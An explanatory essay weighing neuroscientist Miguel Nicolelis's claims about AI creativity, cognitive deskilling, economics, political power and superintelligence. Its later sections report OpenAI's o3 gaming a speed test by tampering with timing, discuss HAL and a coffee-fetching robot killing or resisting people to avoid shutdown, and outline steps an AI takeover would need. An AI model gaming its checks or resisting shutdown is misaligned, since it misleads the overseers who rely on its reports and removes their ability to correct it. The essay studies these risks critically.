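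However, some of Nicolelis's claims could turn out to be false, such as his claim that intuition and creativity are non-computable and his statement in the later talk that no machine generates knowledge. Everything a digital computer does is computable, so if a computer produces work that requires creativity, at least that kind of creativity is computable. Mathematics is a good place to check, because a proof is either valid or not, and because Nicolelis has singled out mathematicians' intuition.

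### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by rescaling the grid. Suppose neighbouring points are 1 apart. Since 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65, a point has partners at distance √65 in several directions, 16 in all. Shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, and nearly every point in a large grid has 16 partners, which makes about 8n pairs. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give more partners but need a bigger grid. The total grows as

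n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed for nearly 80 years.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The company described it as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a δ this small is enough to disprove the conjecture, because the corresponding term in the conjecture shrinks to zero as n grows.

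The proof starts with the standard trick of treating the grid point (a, b) as the single number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers have prime factors of their own, and those factors produce the many partners. Erdős used more and more primes within this number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version. In the larger systems, each number corresponds to a point with f coordinates, each a complex number like a + bi, and these points form a regular lattice. They take the lattice points inside a box. Some numbers in the system have size exactly 1 in every coordinate, so adding one of them to a point moves it exactly one unit in each coordinate. The point stays in the box unless it was near the edge. They then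 keep only one coordinate of each point. This gives a set of points on an ordinary plane, each still exactly one unit from the points it could move to.

The gain comes from letting f grow. There are at most C^f points, with C now a different constant, and the average point has at least c^f partners, where c is also constant and greater than 1. So

number of pairs ≥ ½ · n · c^f ≥ ½ · n^(1+δ), where δ = log c / log C

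This works only if the number systems can grow without the lattice becoming too sparse. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that endless families of such systems exist.

### Did it take creativity?

Number theorists had long used these families, some of them to design error-correcting codes. The new step was to apply ever larger number systems to a problem about points on a plane, and people had good reason to miss it. Sawin explains that in any one fixed system, the natural generalisation of Erdős's method gives only Erdős's own rate, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger systems, but he found the idea "very scary" and made no progress.

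Several of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper give Nicolelis some support. Victor Wang thinks the model probably drew on earlier work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Melanie Matchett Wood criticises the model's paper for not properly citing related work, and believes a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one. Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He suspects a fairly short list of hints would have led an expert to the counterexample.

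Yet Gowers would also have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Arul Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". "Recombination" describes what the model did, but it also describes a great deal of admired human mathematics. If Tsimerman had persisted and found the same construction, hardly anyone would have said it took no creativity. Nicolelis would have to credit both Tsimerman and the model with creativity, or neither, unless by "creativity" he means an inner experience, in which case he is no longer predicting what machines can produce.

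The evidence about intuition is weaker. Shankar noticed that the model spent most of its effort on a counterexample, against expert opinion, and suggests good intuition as one explanation. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI released only a "rewritten summary" of the model's reasoning, and Wood notes that one success doesn't show how often AI has been wrong. Both points matter for judging how good the model is, but they give Nicolelis less support, because he rules out machine creativity altogether and a single success is enough to refute that.

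The result also seems to count as knowledge. Bloom, Sawin and others soon used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

Three more results followed in 2026. By July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another, had been found with the AI model Fable. Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was easy to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that gave a counterexample settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

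A computer has checked the Riemann proof's 17.4 million lines of code, but experts can't yet explain exactly how the proof works, according to *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* (Vaiano, 2026). Nicolelis could reasonably reply that a proof nobody understands isn't yet knowledge in the full sense. This is his best reply about knowledge, but it doesn't apply to the unit distance proof, which takes only a few pages and which a graduate student in number theory could follow.

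Another fallback is to demand that AI ask better questions instead of giving better answers. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who argued that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has posed a question on a par with Riemann's. Häggström considers this moving the goalposts. Hardly any humans have posed such a question either, and Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions.

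### What he could still maintain

Nicolelis doesn't appear to have responded publicly to any of these results. Three weeks after OpenAI's announcement he gave an interview about his new book, and Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026) reports it mainly as a warning about political and economic dependence. His September remarks came before the Riemann proof. In July 2023 he predicted that ChatGPT would vanish as quickly as it had grown, according to a headline listed in Revista Fórum's *IA* (2025). That forecast has failed, since ChatGPT was still in use three years later, when Alon and colleagues thanked it for finding them a reference.

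He could still say that the model experienced nothing. The mathematicians called its argument beautiful, but a valid proof is not evidence that the model found it beautiful. He could add that the model had no interest in the problem. Erdős returned to it for decades and offered $500 for an answer, whereas the model worked on it because OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Daniel Litt similarly contrasts mathematicians, who pursue the few questions they are curious about, with AI systems that work through entire lists.

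The differences in bodies and survival are also real. Nicolelis said in September that everything the brain comes into contact with alters its microscopic structure. The connection strengths in a language model normally stay fixed when people use it. A brain also runs on about as much power as a light bulb and belongs to an organism that has to stay alive. Engineers might change some of this by building models that keep learning or robots that must look after themselves, which his phrase "the digital machines that we know" does not rule out. But the model that refuted Erdős had no body and no need to survive, so neither is necessary for original mathematics.

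## Does he think AI is dangerous?

Nicolelis thinks AI is dangerous, mostly because of how it changes the people who use it and how much power it gives the companies that own it. He dismisses predictions that machines will overtake us, and in February 2013 he called the singularity "a bunch of hot air". The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

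In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. He extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power and expected engineers to get much of the software by reverse engineering the brain. Nicolelis thinks such reverse engineering is impossible. Kurzweil had already replied to similar objections in the book, arguing that a digital machine can imitate an analogue process as precisely as anyone likes, and that the brain's design must be manageable because the genome that specifies it would compress to under 100 million bytes. The first reply is sound, but the second is weaker because a genome guides the growth of a brain inside a body and doesn't list its connections.

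Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines. Nicolelis, who has spent much of his career connecting brains to machines, told Deutsche Telekom in 2017 that brain implants would be ethically acceptable only for patients in very severe conditions, such as complete paralysis with no hope of another therapy.

In the 2023 Folha interview that Setzer reprints, Nicolelis said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, had declared AI ten times superior to human intelligence. Nicolelis called this absurd and grouped Hinton with marketers who have no proof. Hinton had been more careful when he spoke to the BBC in May 2023. He said that chatbots were "not more intelligent than us, as far as I can tell", but that they soon might be, because digital intelligence differs from ours. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something and share it instantly, while people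 have to explain things to each other slowly. So Hinton agrees with Nicolelis that AI doesn't work like a brain, and this difference is part of what worries Hinton.

By August 2026 Nicolelis was calling talk of godlike AI "marketing of fear". He told Terra that AI companies say they are creating "a true God" because this makes them look powerful and persuades people to throw money "into the pyramid". He added that the companies' owners and scientific directors know they aren't dealing with intelligence.

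Executives have a motive to exaggerate, but their warnings could still be true, and not everyone who gives such warnings has that motive. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. In 2025 he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They would be unlikely to call for a ban if they were trying to sell the technology. Rohe, who discusses the letter alongside Nicolelis's scepticism, wants to know who is behind such appeals but still thinks it useful to prepare for extreme scenarios.

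### The HAL answer

Later in the Folha interview, Pedro Teixeira asked Nicolelis whether he agreed with researchers and people in the industry about risks to the human species. Nicolelis replied that "the risks are tremendous" and that people must supervise AI tools.

His example was HAL, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As Nicolelis tells it, HAL's mission was to reach a destination with the crew, but everyone forgot to tell it not to kill them. Someone who programs an AI system to achieve a result may not consider that it could do so in an unwanted way.

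Suppose HAL picks whichever plan gives the best chance of arriving. If that chance is 95% with the crew alive and 96% with them dead, HAL kills them, even without hating them, unless someone has made their survival part of the goal. In the film, the astronauts also plan to disconnect HAL, which gives it another reason to kill them, since it can't complete its mission if it's disconnected. The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly argues that a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

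This is close to the standard argument for worrying about advanced AI, but Nicolelis adds his own reason, which is that nobody could give the machine, all at once, every restriction that people have because of evolution. If he is right, the difference he sees between evolved creatures and machines makes AI harder to control.

HAL would not be intelligent by Nicolelis's definition, since it didn't evolve. Yet he accepts that such a machine could kill its crew, so the danger he describes doesn't depend on whether machines are intelligent in his sense. Setzer agrees about supervision and goes further, arguing that someone should check every computer result that affects people before anyone uses it. But he notes that doctors who rely on diagnostic software may lose the ability to make diagnoses themselves, and then they can't supervise it.

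### Do people come to think like computers?

Nicolelis started worrying about that kind of loss before he started worrying about AI companies. In 2015 he told Miles that "we will begin to resemble our machines". He developed the idea in a 2017 essay in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which MindBlog's *Smartphone reprogramming of our brains?* (2017) quotes at length, and returned to it in his 2020 book.

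He reasons that the brain keeps adapting to whatever it encounters, and that digital devices reward people for using them. With enough exposure, the brain may pick up the devices' rigid logic and lose some of its empathy, intuition, creativity and ability to improvise. He presents this as a question in the essay. He suggests that pilots, radiologists and architects who depend on automated systems may gradually lose some of their skills, and ends by asking whether a "Homo digitalis" has already arrived.

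Some of his early evidence was poor. He told Miles that a study had found the average attention span to be eight seconds, one less than a goldfish's. The figure comes from a marketing report by Microsoft Canada, and the BBC looked for research behind it in 2017 and found none. His example of London taxi drivers is better. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire scanned trainees before and after they studied the city's streets, and part of the hippocampus grew in those who qualified. But this doesn't show that satellite navigation damages the brain.

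More recent experiments give him better support. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%. When the researchers took it away, those students did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

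Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in January 2026. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

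A Polish study from 2025 comes closest to what Nicolelis predicted about doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies at four centres that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned to find growths without AI. But the study was observational, and changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the drop.

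The best-known study, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025), is less convincing. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and in the first session 15 of its 18 members had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. But people remember less of a text they didn't compose, and weaker connectivity during an easier task is not a sign of brain damage.

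These studies make it quite likely that people lose skills, or never acquire them, when AI does the work for them. Lack of practice would explain all of this. None of the studies shows that anyone's brain has begun to imitate digital logic, and the experiment with hints suggests that the effect depends a lot on how people use AI. Nicolelis went far beyond this evidence in August 2026, when he told Terra that people might find their memory withering within six months and never again be able to retain what they had just read.

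He also told Miles that people who use the same technology will behave more alike, because a computer always gives the same answer to the same situation. That isn't true of today's chatbots, which choose their words partly at random, but he may still be right that people will behave more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that getting story ideas from an AI model helped people write stories that readers rated higher, but it also made the stories more similar to each other.

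### Work and money

Nicolelis thinks that AI can't replace human work completely, but that employers can still use it to push down pay. He told Folha that an employer can now offer a worker a tenth of their present pay and threaten to use an AI application instead. Even if the AI isn't very good, the threat weakens the worker's position as long as it is believable.

Early evidence from the United States suggests that employers have cut hiring more than pay. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Wages had changed little, but young people who can't find a first job are still worse off. Other causes may have contributed to the fall in employment.

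His claims about the wider economy are less reliable. He told Terra that AI makes no difference to the life of an ordinary person. Yet by July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults were using ChatGPT, according to a study by OpenAI and the economist David Deming, and most of their messages had nothing to do with work. Heavy use doesn't prove that people benefit, so he may mean that they wouldn't be worse off without AI. But in the same interview he said that AI was harming people's memories and that human work in journalism, illustration and audiovisual production was disappearing, which would make a considerable difference to ordinary people.

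He also said American research shows that the great majority of companies have gained nothing financially from AI, and that it costs more than the workers it replaced. He named no study, but he may have had in mind one from MIT's Project NANDA, which reported in 2025 that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI. That figure was based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects, which is thin support for such a precise number. In February 2026, Nicholas Bloom and other economists published a much larger survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years.

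So Nicolelis was roughly right about most firms up to early 2026. But he was wrong to suggest that the gains aren't real. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. He was also wrong to say that fear is AI companies' only source of revenue. OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, although it was spending more than it earned.

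The figure about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, is misleading in a different way. Santos (2025), in *Nicolelis*, reports him as saying that the company "represents" 16% of US GDP and that the AI bubble was about to burst. Nvidia's market value had reached $5 trillion a few weeks earlier, and

$5 trillion / $30.5 trillion ≈ 16%

But the $5 trillion is what investors would pay for the whole company, including its expected future profits, while GDP is what the country produces in one year. Comparing the two is like comparing the price of a house with someone's annual salary. Nvidia's sales over the previous four quarters came to about $187 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, and even that overstates its contribution to GDP because factories in Taiwan make most of its chips.

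The ratio does show how much the stock market depends on one company, which was his main point. A year later, in November 2026, Reuters reported that the Bank of England had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said share prices still looked stretched on some measures. Nicolelis may still be right about a crash, but "about to burst" was premature.

### Democracy and data centres

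In 2026 Nicolelis spoke most urgently about political power. He told Brasil 247 in June, while previewing a new book, that AI companies want governments and individuals to depend permanently on private platforms. He objected to automated systems in the courts and in health care, and to the spread of data centres in Brazil without public debate or a national plan. He said that for the first time people had created something that could endanger their future by preventing them from knowing how to create it themselves.

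Brazil's recent policy partly supports his view. In September 2025 the government introduced tax breaks for data centres by provisional measure, which takes effect before Congress votes on it, so the public had little say. But the government had given some thought to dependence, since companies had to reserve 10% of their computing capacity for the Brazilian market and invest in local research in return.

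Two days after the Brasil 247 report, Santos (2026), in *A democracia representativa está morrendo no mundo todo*, quoted a broader accusation from the same programme. Nicolelis said that young people everywhere are losing hope that politicians will listen to them, and that AI's "overlords" are exploiting this to install a "global technocratic monarchy". A few powerful people in technology have expressed hostility to democracy. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. But such statements are far from showing a common plan among companies that compete fiercely and disagree about regulation. A handful of firms could also gain too much power without any plan, if courts, hospitals and ministries came to rely on them.

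Nicolelis also explores this fear in his novel *Nada Mais Será Como Antes* ("Nothing Will Be the Same Again"), which involves a silent conspiracy to control people's minds, according to the Santos Dumont Institute's *Autograph session with Miguel Nicolelis in Natal takes place on August 18th* (2025).

### Does superintelligence require a brain?

Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Nicolelis rules it out for the same reason he rules out simulating a brain. When Teixeira asked him about the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast that human minds might be obsolete in the labour market by 2037, he replied that the mind is full of non-computable phenomena.

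This assumes that a machine must reproduce a brain to outperform one. Nicolelis makes an exception for chess. But the AI systems that made mathematical discoveries in 2026 don't simulate brains either, and neither do the ones that do everyday writing and programming. His argument is relevant to Kurzweil, who expected to learn from the brain's design, but it has little bearing on fears that don't involve copying brains.

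Two of those people are Hinton and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

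Current models already behave in ways that support Christiano's concern. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster but tampered with the timing so that the program only looked fast. When METR asked it ten times whether the user had wanted this, it answered no every time. o3 could evidently identify what people wanted and still cheated to raise its score, whereas HAL's programmers had forgotten to state a limit.

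Cheating in a test requires far less than taking over the world, and METR's result doesn't support any particular date for a takeover. To take over, AI systems would also have to plan over long periods, hide what they were doing and gain enough control of computers, money or people that nobody could stop them. But none of these steps requires consciousness, living tissue or a faithful copy of a brain.

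Some of Nicolelis's other arguments do bear on theirs. One is that machines have no evolved drive to survive, so it is fair to ask why they would seek power. HAL suggests they might because staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any goal. Researchers have to study AI systems to find out whether training makes them pursue goals persistently enough to do this.

His football stadium example illustrates a practical obstacle to an AI takeover. AI systems depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres, and acting reliably in the physical world is harder than answering questions about it. These limits could delay a takeover or give people time to notice one. They offer less protection if AI can persuade or pay people to do the physical work, or if robots improve.

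Non-computability is, if anything, a reason to worry more about AI. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues imagined a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever cause harm. Given any harmless program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore no method can tell, for every possible AI system, whether it is safe. Engineers could restrict themselves to systems they know how to check, but today's large models are not among them.

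Nicolelis and Christiano both want people to supervise AI. Christiano fears that supervision will fail once the systems understand their work better than the people checking it. The studies of students and doctors add to this concern, because people who hand over their work to AI may become worse at judging it.

The political danger can also make loss of control more likely. A government that relies on one company's AI to run its courts and hospitals would struggle to switch it off, whoever or whatever was misusing it. Nicolelis told Terra that this future "is not inevitable" and that alternatives exist. Hinton and the others who signed the 2025 letter must agree, since they asked for a ban.
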